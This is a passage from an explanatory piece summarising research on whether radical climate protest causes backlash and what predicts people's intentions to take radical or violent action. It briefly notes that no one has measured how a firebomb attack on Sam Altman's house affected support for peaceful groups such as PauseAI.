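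Reviews of the field differ in emphasis. EHN's *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* describes a review of 50 studies, which found that climate protests shifted opinion without a backlash. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* covers a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found both positive and negative effects and judged negative ones more likely when radicals use violence. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme protesters lost sympathy but the wider climate movement did not. Almost all of this research concerns blockades and throwing paint or soup. Nobody has measured how the firebomb at Sam Altman's house affected support for peaceful groups such as PauseAI, and studies of those other tactics are a weak basis for guessing.

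*Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* followed 1,427 supporters of climate action for a year and asked what kinds of protest they intended to join. Moral conviction and anger predicted lawful activism well, but predicted law-breaking or violent action weakly at best. People who intended to take radical action tended to believe in climate change less firmly than other supporters, and the best predictor of radical intentions was feeling that their own side had suffered more than its opponents. Many people never act on such intentions, but the findings still count against the common assumption that a movement's extremists are the members who take its central claim most seriously.
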